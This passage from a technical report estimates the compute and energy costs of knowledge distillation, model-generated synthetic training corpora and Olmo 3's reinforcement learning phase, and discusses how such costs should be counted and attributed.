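FLOP formulas assume that a teacher's passes take as much compute as the arithmetic predicts. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured electricity instead. They sampled the power draw of a single Nvidia H100 every half second and estimated the processor's share. They used a 32-billion-parameter teacher and fine-tuned students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on instruction following, mathematics and programming. All the models came from the open OLMo 2 family.

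The researchers trained each student in three ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, it trained on the answers already in the dataset. In logit distillation, it trained on a mixture of those answers and the teacher's 100 highest-scoring tokens at each position, which the researchers had stored in advance. In text distillation, it trained on new answers that the teacher wrote. The table gives average energy in kilowatt-hours. The totals also include small amounts for preparing data and testing the models.

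| | 1B student | 7B student | 13B student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning: student's training | 6.30 | 18.45 | 33.15 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning: total | 7.00 | 19.50 | 34.60 |
| Logit distillation: teacher | 11.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| Logit distillation: student's training | 5.20 | 16.35 | 30.05 |
| Logit distillation: total | 16.90 | 28.40 | 42.50 |
| Teacher's share of that total | 65% | 39% | 26% |
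| Text distillation: teacher | 10.60 | 10.60 | 10.60 |
| Text distillation: student's training | 5.35 | 16.60 | 28.65 |
| Text distillation: total | 16.65 | 28.25 | 40.70 |
| Teacher's share of that total | 64% | 38% | 26% |

The teacher does the same amount of computation whatever the student's size, so its share of the energy is largest for the smallest student. At 1 billion parameters, distillation took about 2.4 times as much energy as ordinary fine-tuning for a nearly identical quality score (0.70 or 0.71 compared with 0.69, where 1 matches the teacher). At the larger sizes, distillation took more energy and gave a worse model. The 13-billion-parameter student scored 0.99 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.82 after logit distillation and 0.85 after text distillation.

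Distilled students did train with a little less energy, because they stopped improving sooner and the researchers ended each run at that point. If several runs share one set of teacher outputs, these savings can add up to more than the teacher's energy. Lambert and Luccioni calculate the break-even number of runs as:

N = (teacher's energy) / (energy of ordinary training − energy of distilled training)

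For logit distillation, N is 10 at 1 billion parameters, 5.2 at 7 billion and 3.5 at 13 billion. For text distillation it is 11.2, 5.7 and 2.4. (The paper prints 23 for the last of these, apparently a lost dash in "2–3".)

These thresholds make distillation look better than it is in two ways. They compare only energy, so a developer who reached break-even at 7 or 13 billion parameters would still have worse models. They also count training runs, which may include repeats and trials of different settings that nobody intends to release. Sharing the teacher's outputs among only the three students in the study wouldn't reach break-even, because their combined savings are 6.3 kWh for logit distillation and 7.3 kWh for text distillation, while the teacher's energy use is 11.0 and 10.6 kWh.

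The distilled 7-billion-parameter students scored 0.78 and 0.79, well short of the 13-billion-parameter model's 0.99, so they weren't good enough to replace it. The usual argument for distillation, that a small model saves energy every time someone uses it, therefore doesn't apply here.

The study leaves out the teacher's pretraining, so in FLOP terms it is closest to a generation-inclusive count. A lineage count would make distillation look much worse. The study also leaves out the students' own pretraining, which is the same in all three procedures, and the energy used to manufacture the hardware.

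The ordinary students may also have been trained on another model's output. For its mathematics data, the study cites a paper whose title calls the data a "distilled reasoning dataset", which means another model wrote the solutions. The baseline doesn't include the energy used to write them. If that model was stronger than the 32-billion-parameter teacher, this could also help explain why the ordinary students did better.

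These energy shares also don't convert directly into FLOP. For a single pass over the same text, running a 32-billion-parameter teacher should take 10.7 times as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter student, but the measured energy ratio was 2.1. The gap may exist because the students went over the data more than once and because small models often use a large chip inefficiently.

### What distillation papers report

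Lambert and Luccioni write that earlier work usually reports the student's savings and omits the teacher's compute. They recommend publishing the student's figure, the total including the teacher, and the number of students that share the teacher's outputs. Later papers still often give only the student's figure.

The main result of the October 2026 paper by Ma and colleagues is that their new method beats the strongest rival by 2.3 percentage points with 12.4% less "student training compute" (16.42 GPU-hours against 18.75). Unusually, they disclose in an appendix that this measure excludes the reinforcement learning that prepared the teacher and the student text used for it.

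The paper gives no GPU-hours for preparing the teacher, but it gives enough detail for a rough estimate. The teacher trained for 128 steps, each with 32 tasks and 8 attempts per task, which makes 32,768 attempts. The best student came from step 36 of its own training, with 128 problems per step. If the student made one attempt per problem, that is 4,608 attempts. Suppose that all attempts averaged 3,239 tokens, the figure the paper gives for the student:

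- Preparing the teacher: 32,768 × 3,239 × 8 × 4 billion = 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP
- Training the student, with the teacher's scoring: 4,608 × 3,239 × (8 × 1.7 billion + 2 × 4 billion) = 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP

The 8 covers both writing each token and training on it. On these assumptions, the excluded stage took about ten times as much compute as the reported one. If the teacher's attempts were only a third as long, the excluded stage would still have taken more than three times as much.

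The headline comparison is still fair despite the omission, because the rival method's teacher also went through 128 steps of reinforcement learning. But the paper also tested the rival method with the original, unprepared teacher, and that student scored 45.33%, almost the same as the 45.35% with the trained teacher. The new method's 2.3-point gain over this version required all the compute used to prepare its teacher. If a reader saw only the student's GPU-hours, the new method would seem to save compute.

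Wang and colleagues measure compute in passes per update. They count two forward passes and one backward pass for their method, ordinary reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation alike, and call the extra compute of using a larger teacher marginal. The comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher. The teacher had twice as many parameters as the largest student and trained for one epoch on the same problems, so preparing it probably took about as much compute as training the student.

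Counting only the student's compute is reasonable when comparing how well several methods use a given teacher. The figure is misleading if someone takes it as the compute needed to produce the model from scratch.

### How far the results reach

These experiments are much smaller than commercial training runs. Training a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, the largest model size and token count in the Apple study, would take 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the usual estimate for Behemoth. Lambert and Luccioni used about 2,000 H100-hours in total, compared with the 2.38 million Meta reported for Maverick alone. Lambert and Luccioni warn that their energy figures and break-even numbers apply only to their own setup.

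The kind of training matters as well as the scale. The Apple law covers logit distillation during pretraining, and the Apple researchers expect it to extend to text distillation but can't confirm this. The law predicts loss on web text. Most of the Apple models scored close to chance on GSM8K and MMLU, standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about reasoning, which is what many developers now use distillation for. It also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4.

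The arithmetic for a teacher's scoring and training is the same at any scale. A capacity gap probably exists at larger scales too, since it has appeared in many settings, but the small-scale fit can't predict where it begins for a teacher like Behemoth.

The finding that ordinary training beats distillation whenever the teacher's training compute is counted is the one least likely to hold for the largest models. It assumes that a developer can always use the compute saved on the teacher to train the student on more text, and the calculation allowed for far more text than exists. A developer who has run out of good text would have to repeat it, and might then gain more from a teacher. An earlier study of image models by Beyer and colleagues, who repeated their data many times, found that distillation worked best in very long training runs. The Apple researchers found the opposite with mostly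 fresh text, and list the earlier study's repeated data as one of several possible reasons for the difference.

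## Synthetic training text: Phi-4, Kimi K2 and Nemotron

The researchers in the previous section ran each teacher for students they had already chosen. A developer can also have a model write text in bulk, store it, and train on it later. The compute is still 2 FLOP per generator parameter per token, but it is harder to find out how many tokens the generator processed and which model it processed them for.

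### Phi-4

Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, got more than half of its training tokens from text generated by other models. It has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Microsoft had tried the idea on a small scale the year before with phi-1.5. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), that model was trained on roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text, built around 20,000 topics.

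For Phi-4, Microsoft made 50 kinds of synthetic dataset, including exercises, discussions and worked solutions. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, give the final mixture. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens, from 290 billion unique tokens that the model saw 13.8 times each. Rewritten web pages made up another 15%, from a further 290 billion tokens seen 5.2 times each. Some of the code was synthetic too. (The report also puts the 50 datasets at about 400 billion tokens, which is hard to square with either 290 or 580 billion.)

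The report describes OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher for Phi-4, though it doesn't say which model wrote each dataset. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size. If the generator had 100 billion active parameters, writing 580 billion tokens would have taken 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 14% of the compute used to train Phi-4. The share is fairly small because Microsoft reused each token many times in training. But the estimate covers only the text Microsoft kept, and Microsoft doesn't say how much it discarded.

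### From seed text to finished corpus

Most pipelines start from existing text. For Phi-4, Microsoft selected web pages, books and code with educational value, cut them into passages and scored each passage. NVIDIA ran several quality classifiers over every document in its web crawl and kept each document's highest score. Classifiers are small, so they use little compute per token, but they have to process the whole crawl, including the text the developer doesn't use.

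The developer combines each seed with a prompt, such as an instruction to turn the passage into questions and answers. Writing the prompts takes negligible compute, but if the developer uses five prompts on the same passage, the generator usually processes that passage five times.

Generating the text may take several rounds. Microsoft had a model criticise and revise its own drafts, so the finished text could be a small part of what the model wrote.

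Filtering adds more compute. To select questions for Phi-4, Microsoft generated several answers to each one, then dropped the questions where all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard or unclear). It used the majority answer as the answer key. A majority answer is often better than a single one, which may help explain how Phi-4 beat its teacher by 80.4% to 74.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. If so, the discarded answers contributed to the result, even though Phi-4 never trained on them.

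Deduplication compares fingerprints of documents and takes almost no FLOP. But if it happens after generation, the compute used to generate the duplicates is wasted. NVIDIA removed duplicates from its GitHub code before generation.

Developers usually publish the size of the finished corpus and sometimes name the model that generated it. They rarely publish how many tokens that model read, how many of the tokens it wrote were filtered out, or how much compute the grading models used.

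Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model writes 1 trillion tokens, and a 3-billion-parameter student trains on them once:

- Writing the corpus: 2 × 30 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22 FLOP
- Writing ten candidates for each one kept: 2 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10^23 FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Generation takes 3.3 times as much compute as training if the developer keeps everything, and 33 times as much if it keeps one candidate in ten. A grader as large as the generator would have to read all ten candidates, which would add another 6 × 10^23. Leaving out reading and grading, the ratio is:

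generation / training = generator size / (3 × student size × passes over the corpus × share kept)

If the student trained on the corpus ten times, as Phi-4 roughly did, the ratios would fall to 0.33 and 3.3.

### Rewording text that already exists

Much synthetic pretraining text is reworded from web pages or reference works, partly because good originals are scarce. Strict quality filters discard about 90% of web data (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025, *Nemotron-CC*), leaving too little for very long training runs.

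The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rewording to produce training text for Kimi K2 in 2025. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. According to its technical report, Moonshot prompted a model to reword text in different styles and from different perspectives. The model rewrote long documents one chunk at a time, with the earlier chunks as context, and Moonshot then compared the meaning of each new version with that of the original. For mathematics, Moonshot rewrote documents as study notes.

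Moonshot also ran a small test showing that the extra compute used for rewording can improve a model's accuracy. A model trained on the original text ten times answered 23.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The score rose to 27.4% with one rewording repeated ten times, and to 28.9% with ten different rewordings, each seen once. The 6ND figure is about the same in all three cases because the number of training tokens is roughly the same. For its large corpora, Moonshot reworded each text at most twice. Its report gives neither the size of the rewriting model nor the number of tokens that model generated, so the compute used to generate Kimi K2's synthetic text is unknown.

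NVIDIA discloses more. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 3.2 billion active parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It also names the generator for most of the new synthetic data. It doesn't give a token total for the synthetic code, but the total is 413 billion when summed from the counts in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which describes a later model that reuses the data.

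| Data | Generator | Tokens | FLOP to write them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded web pages | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 billion active | 2.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Synthetic and rewritten code | Qwen3 32B | 413 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Web pages containing code, cleaned up | Phi-4, 14 billion | 428 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Graduate-level science questions with reasoning | Qwen3-235B-A22B, 22 billion active | 31.7 billion | 1.4 × 10^21 |

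These four add up to 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 11% of the model's own training. The code took twice as much compute as the web pages despite having a fifth as many tokens, because its generator uses all 32 billion parameters for every token. NVIDIA previously reworded web pages with the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo (*Nemotron-H*, 2025), so switching generators cut the compute per token to about a quarter.

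The science questions show how much the finished token count can understate the compute used to generate a dataset. NVIDIA generated examples from 9 million documents but trained only on those from 4.5 million. Counting the unused examples doubles the compute, to about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The generator also used up to 8,192 reasoning tokens to compose each question, which could add another 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The total might then be more than four times the figure in the table. For text translated into English, NVIDIA ran a further filter after training had begun and removed 10.6% of the tokens from the public release.

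A lineage count would be much larger. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the 235-billion-parameter model took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is ten times the compute used to train Nemotron 3 Nano itself, although the Qwen3 model generated only a few specialised datasets for it. NVIDIA also used answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that many developers have used as a teacher.

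### Converting GPU-hours into FLOP

NVIDIA's account of its pretraining data doesn't give the GPU-hours used to generate synthetic text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published the GPU-hours for FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares FinePhrase with three earlier corpora, using figures reported by the developers of those corpora. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures, using an H100's peak rate of about 990 trillion operations a second.

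| Corpus | Generator | Tokens | H100-hours | FLOP to write the tokens | Share of the chips' peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 486 billion | 14,700 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 3% |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 400 billion | 352,000 | 5.6 × 10^22 | 4% |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B, 13 billion active | 25 billion | over 10,000 | 6.5 × 10^20 | under 2% |
| SYNTH | Fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 | – | – |

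These shares are so low partly because the tokens column leaves out the text that the generators read. FinePhrase's generator read a 350-billion-token sample of web text four times, once for each of four prompts. Reading those 1.4 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, almost three times as much compute as writing the output. Including it brings the total to 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 12% of peak. The rest of the gap is probably because generation produces only one or a few tokens at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

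Converting FinePhrase's GPU-hours to FLOP at 40% utilisation, a normal figure for training, gives 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of more than three. The hardware method therefore needs a separate, lower utilisation figure for generation.

The 14,700 GPU-hours were calculated from a speed test. Hugging Face writes that the real run took closer to two weeks on 100 GPUs because of restarts and failed workers, which could mean up to about 34,000 GPU-hours. The experiments that led to the recipe took 12.7 GPU-years, or 111,000 GPU-hours, more than seven times the planned production run. A count of the whole project's compute would include them.

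### What the uncounted compute buys

Niklaus and colleagues tested synthetic text by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, half synthetic and half ordinary web text. Models trained with the best ordinary web corpus averaged 13.77 over 12 benchmarks. Those trained with the best part of FinePhrase, in which the generator turned documents into tables with a question and answer, averaged 17.18. Repeated runs with different random seeds varied by less than half a point, so random variation between runs does not explain the 3.41-point gain.

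Each of these models took 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP to train. Generating the synthetic half of the training text took about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP more, or roughly 1.4 × 10^20 if the generator processed as many input tokens per output token as it did for FinePhrase. With generation included, the better model's total compute could therefore be nearly twice its 6ND figure.

It's less clear how general the gain is, because much of it came from reading comprehension, where the synthetic text looks a lot like the test. The table format raised the score on one such benchmark by 18.7 points but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Microsoft saw a similar split when it trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. The model scored 12.1 points higher than the older Phi-3 on a programming test and 14.8 points lower on a trivia test.

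A larger generator didn't help much. With the same prompt, a student trained on text from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 15.31, while one trained on text from the 27-billion-parameter version scored 14.76. The result held roughly for students of up to 6.2 billion parameters. As with the capacity gap in distillation, generation compute poorly predicts how much the student gains. This may not apply to difficult reasoning problems, where the generator has to solve the problem as well as reword text.

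The benefit can also be measured as training speed. Hugging Face cites a study of more than 1,000 models in which a mixture with about 30% reworded text made pretraining 5 to 10 times faster. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* reports training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data, and 2.7 times faster than on Nemotron's synthetic text. DatologyAI sells data curation and was testing its own product. Niklaus and colleagues tried two of the *BeyondWeb* prompts, and neither beat the best web corpus, but they couldn't test the full dataset because it isn't public.

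If even the lower end of that range is right, rewording text with a small generator saves far more compute than it uses. Most of the benefit would then be a real gain in efficiency, and the model's compute count wouldn't be comparable with that of a model trained on web text, even with the generation compute added.

### Nautile-370M and its four teachers

Small developers can now draw on several large models at once. *Nautile-370M* (Chenebaux, 2026) describes a 371-million-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of web text and 250 billion from SYNTH. Chenebaux added about 4 million documents from four open-weight teachers: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Harder and easier tasks were assigned to different teachers. Before generating each document, the teacher was given five similar examples from SYNTH.

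The 600 billion tokens come to 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, although a table in the paper gives about 0.8 trillion tokens, which would come to 1.8 × 10^21. The teachers' compute is harder to estimate. Their parameter counts are public, but Chenebaux doesn't give the length of the documents or each teacher's share of them. If the documents and examples averaged 1,000 tokens, the teachers processed 24 billion tokens. That would take 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP if GPT-OSS-20B (3.6 billion active parameters) processed them all, and 2.0 × 10^21 if Mistral Large 3 (41 billion) did. SYNTH's 4,000 GPU-hours come to about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP at FinePhrase's utilisation.

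Chenebaux compares Nautile-370M with other models of similar size and lists their training tokens. Nautile-370M averages 35.7% with 0.8 trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5 0.5B averages 32.4% with 18 trillion. By 6ND, Nautile-370M took a thirtieth of Qwen2.5 0.5B's training compute. Including the compute used to generate its synthetic text raises that to between a fifteenth and a tenth, though Qwen2.5's figure leaves out any synthetic text of its own. A lineage count would reverse the comparison, since each trillion tokens of Mistral Large 3's training took 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 100 times Nautile-370M's entire training.

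### Who should be charged for a corpus

Nautile-370M's developer didn't make SYNTH, and other developers also use NVIDIA's corpora. The German and English model described above got at least a sixth of its training tokens from NVIDIA's synthetic data. It was also trained three times on code pages that Phi-4 had cleaned, which the model's data table labels "Actual" rather than synthetic. Phi-4 was itself trained on GPT-4o's output, so the full lineage would go back through two companies to GPT-4o, whose size is unknown.

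Licence terms sometimes carry over from the model that generated the training text to the model trained on it, even where compute figures leave out the generating model. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that anyone who publicly releases a model trained on one of the NVIDIA datasets must follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, because Qwen and DeepSeek models generated the text.

A published corpus can reasonably be treated like any other dataset, because the compute used to generate it is already spent and training another model on it requires no more generation. Counting FinePhrase's 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP in full for every model trained on it, or dividing it among those models, would raise the same problems as for a teacher with many students.

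That argument is much weaker for a corpus that a developer makes for a particular model. Microsoft would presumably not have generated most of Phi-4's data without Phi-4, so the compute used to generate it was part of making the model, as the training run was. Exempting that compute would also make it easy for developers to lower a reported total by shifting compute from training to data generation. Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that contributes directly to a model's parameter updates, with specific exclusions. Generating a corpus for a particular model seems to fit that description better than generating one that a developer downloads years later.

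The most workable rule is probably to count the compute used to generate a corpus toward the model it was made for, and not toward later models that use it. A developer could game this rule by publishing a corpus just before training on it, or by naming a small test model as the one it was made for. The European Union's guidelines instead distinguish between public and non-public synthetic data. Either approach is hard to apply to a corpus bought from a company like DatologyAI, because the seller knows how much compute it took to generate and the buyer may not.

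None of these rules can account for unlabeled model-written text that a developer picks up from the web, because nobody knows which model wrote it, how many drafts came first, or how much of it is in a given crawl.

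## Olmo 3: what a reinforcement learning phase costs when its records are public

Developers rarely say how much of their generated training text they discarded, and most say even less about their reinforcement learning rollouts. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, is an exception. It released its Olmo 3 models in late 2025 with their data, their code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from each training stage. That is enough to reconstruct most of a reinforcement learning run and compare its FLOP with the chip time it took.

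Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 trained each base model on about 6 trillion tokens, then turned it into a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, in three stages. Ai2 first used supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

### The run in numbers

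At each step, the model made eight attempts at every prompt in a batch covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked the answers to the first three kinds of prompt, and another model graded the chat answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the settings below, and the totals follow from them.

| | 7B Think | 32B Think |
| --- | --- | --- |
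| Steps | 1,400 | 750 |
| Prompts per step | 64 | 128 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 8 | 8 |
| Rollouts trained on | 716,800 | 768,000 |
| Tokens trained on, at 14,628 per rollout | 10.5 billion | 11.2 billion |
| GPUs generating rollouts | 56 | 160 |
| GPUs updating the model | 16 | 64 |
| Duration | about 15 days | about 5 days |
| GPU-hours | 26,000 | 27,000 |
| FLOP to generate the rollouts | 1.5 × 10^20 | 7.2 × 10^20 |
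| FLOP to train on them | 4.4 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| Total as a share of the base model's FLOP | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Total as a share of the base model's GPU-hours | 12% | 2.6% |

The rollout length is the least certain input. Ettinger and colleagues give a mean of 14,628 tokens in one place and "more than 10K" in another. At 10,000 tokens, the FLOP figures would fall by about a third.

For the base models, 6ND gives 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 7 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10^24 at 32 billion. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later Ai2 model, gives the same figure for Olmo 3 7B. Adding the reinforcement learning run wouldn't change that rounded figure.

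### What each rollout token costs

If a developer uses every rollout, each token costs 8N FLOP, 2N to write it and 6N to train on it. A scoring model with M parameters adds 2M for each token it reads. If only a share k of the rollouts reaches the update, the developer still has to generate and score the rest:

FLOP per token trained on = 6N + (2N + 2M) / k

With no scoring model, keeping one rollout in three costs 12N per token, half of it for generation.

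Ai2 discarded every group in which all eight attempts earned the same reward and kept generating until the batch was full. The earlier DAPO method sampled three times as many prompts as each batch needed. The 7B run probably wasted much less. Its dataset had 104,869 prompts, and 1,400 full batches would use 89,600. If the run went through the data once, as Ai2's description suggests, it discarded about 15% of the groups, which raises the compute per token only from 8N to about 8.3N.

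Ai2 kept the waste low partly by using compute beforehand. Before the 7B run, it had the starting checkpoint attempt each prompt eight times and removed prompts the checkpoint solved more than 62.5% of the time. The remaining prompts alone account for about 839,000 attempts, more than the run trained on. If those attempts were as long as the ones in the run, they took another 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Ai2 then reused the filtered list for the 32B model.

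Alibaba's Qwen3 32B graded the answers to chat prompts, which made up about a fifth of all prompts. In the 7B run, the grader used about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP if it processed whole rollouts of average length, and far less if it processed only the final answers. The higher figure is nearly as much as the 7B model used to generate all its rollouts.

Some recipes also run a frozen copy of the starting model over each rollout, to keep the model being trained from drifting too far from it. Ai2 skipped this pass, saving 2N per token. Erben and colleagues would count the equivalent pass in DPO, because its outputs are useless for training any other model.

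Erben and colleagues apply the same test to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used about 540 times as much compute to search for each move as to train on it. The positions it generated were valuable mainly for training that version of the network, so they count all of the search compute. To match that ratio of generation to training with Olmo 3, Ai2 would have had to train on only about one in every 1,600 rollouts.

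### Fewer operations, more chip time

Generating Olmo 3's rollouts took a third as many FLOP as training on them, but far more chip time. The 7B run used seven eight-GPU machines for generation and two for updates, and the updating machines spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that generation took about 14 times as much compute as training, where compute means GPU time in use, or 7 / (2 × 0.25). For the 32B run, which used 20 machines for generation and 8 for updates, they give a ratio of 5, but the same arithmetic, 20 / (8 × 0.25), gives 10.

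Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each one. A chip can generate several rollouts at once so that they share each read, but it still spends most of its time moving weights rather than multiplying. An update is faster because the rollout already exists and the chip can process thousands of its tokens together. In Ai2's benchmark, generation with the final software used 43% of the chips' memory bandwidth but only 1% of their peak arithmetic speed. Pretraining reached 41–43% of peak arithmetic speed.

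The production figures fit this pattern. In the 32B run, the generating GPUs averaged about 1% of their peak and the updating GPUs about 8%. Since the updating GPUs were idle three quarters of the time, they must have averaged about 32% while working.

Better software can cut GPU-hours without changing the FLOP. The first version of Ai2's software took 14 days on 72 GPUs to go through the 7B model's prompts once. A later version took 7 days on 40 GPUs, cutting the total from 24,000 GPU-hours to 6,700. One improvement was to start a new rollout as soon as another finished. Otherwise, GPUs with short rollouts would have waited for the longest one, wasting up to 54% of their capacity. Another was to load new weights while rollouts were still in progress, which more than doubled generation speed in the benchmark.

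The choice of unit can change which stage looks larger. The 32B model's supervised fine-tuning covered 45.2 billion tokens and used 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, three times as much as its reinforcement learning. But one fine-tuning run took only about 9,200 GPU-hours, a third as many as reinforcement learning.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis (Denain and Wu, 2026), converts the FLOP of Chinese companies' models into dollars using an assumed utilisation rate for reinforcement learning. The main text assumes 5–20%, but the appendix gives 1–10%, as the 10th and 90th percentiles. For pretraining, both give 15–35%. The geometric means of the two reinforcement learning ranges are 10% and about 3%, so the same FLOP would cost roughly three times as much under the appendix's assumption.

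Ai2's records fit the appendix better. Across all its GPUs, the 32B run averaged about 3% utilisation. The 7B run averaged 0.6% with the old software and would have reached about 2.5% with the new software. Companies with larger models and more engineers may achieve higher utilisation, so we can't tell from these figures which range suits MiniMax or Z.ai, the companies Denain and Wu studied. Converting the 32B run's GPU-hours to FLOP at 40% utilisation, a pretraining assumption, would overstate the total by a factor of 13.

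### How large the phase has become

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts all post-training for DeepSeek-V3, including reinforcement learning, at 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. Reinforcement learning soon took a larger share. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. For DeepSeek-V3.2, in late 2025, DeepSeek reported a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of that used for pretraining.

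After the first release, Ai2 continued the 32B model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. The two runs together took about 140,000 GPU-hours, or 13% of the base model's total, so Olmo also passed the 10% mark. If the extension did as many FLOP per GPU-hour as the first run, the two runs used only about 1.3% of the base model's FLOP. DeepSeek's 10% is also a share of cost, so its share of FLOP may be much smaller too.

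The extra training did improve the model. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, studied how such gains depend on compute. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, including a single run of 100,000 hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Their recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques, including dropping prompts that produce no learning signal and retiring those the model already solves at least 90% of the time. They fitted this curve to the pass rate on problems they had held out of training:

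R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling the run approaches, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value fitted for ScaleRL in one comparison, doubling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 80% of its possible gain, and doubling it again takes it only to 94%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

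The performance ceiling depends on the method as well as the compute. In one experiment, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 without changing the number of operations. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The same reinforcement learning compute can therefore produce quite different improvements.

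ScaleRL's headline figure of 100,000 GB200 hours is also hard to convert into FLOP, because the result depends on utilisation. A GB200's peak is about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so the total would be 9 × 10^21 FLOP at 1% utilisation and 1.8 × 10^23 at 20%.

The final run can also be a small part of the total work. For Olmo 3, Ai2 tested individual datasets with runs of 500 to 1,000 steps each, while the final 7B run took 1,400. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, found that generation took most of the time and energy in reinforcement learning. It also reports that about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer were used to generate data for fine-tuning and DPO and to filter prompts for reinforcement learning. Frontier's AMD chips are slower than H100s, but even at 1% utilisation those hours would come to more than 3 × 10^22 FLOP, over ten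 times the 32B model's first reinforcement learning run. A generation-inclusive count limited to the final run's rollouts would miss nearly all of this compute.

### What the run leaves in the weights

Most developers don't publish such records, so an outsider might hope to estimate the compute from the model's weights. Reinforcement learning tends to change these in a recognisable way. Mukherjee and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) that it left all but about 5–30% of a model's parameters effectively unchanged.

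Olmo 3's settings suggest one reason. With the optimisers commonly used for language models, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The 7B run had a learning rate of 0.000001 and 1,400 steps, so it could move a weight by at most about 0.0014. Supervised fine-tuning had a much higher learning rate and far more steps, so its limit was hundreds of times higher. Developers also commonly store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In that format, a weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00006 to change the stored value, which would take about 60 reinforcement learning steps in the same direction.

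Sparse changes alone don't prove that reinforcement learning took place. Ai2 ran DPO on the 7B model for fewer steps than reinforcement learning and at less than a tenth of the learning rate, so DPO may have left even fewer visible changes.

The changes in the weights also don't show how much compute the run took. How far the weights move depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, but FLOP also depends on how many rollouts each step used, how long they were and how many the developer discarded. If Ai2 had doubled the length of every rollout, the FLOP would have doubled, but the limit on how far the weights could move would have stayed the same.

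The amount of information in the rewards isn't proportional to FLOP either. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and only about 0.47 bits if the model succeeds nine times in ten. The one-bit limit is the same for a 30,000-token rollout as for a 300-token one, though the longer rollout takes about 100 times as much compute. If every reward in the 7B run had been pass or fail, the whole run would have supplied at most 716,800 bits, or 90 kilobytes, for 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Partial credit and graded chat answers can carry somewhat more.

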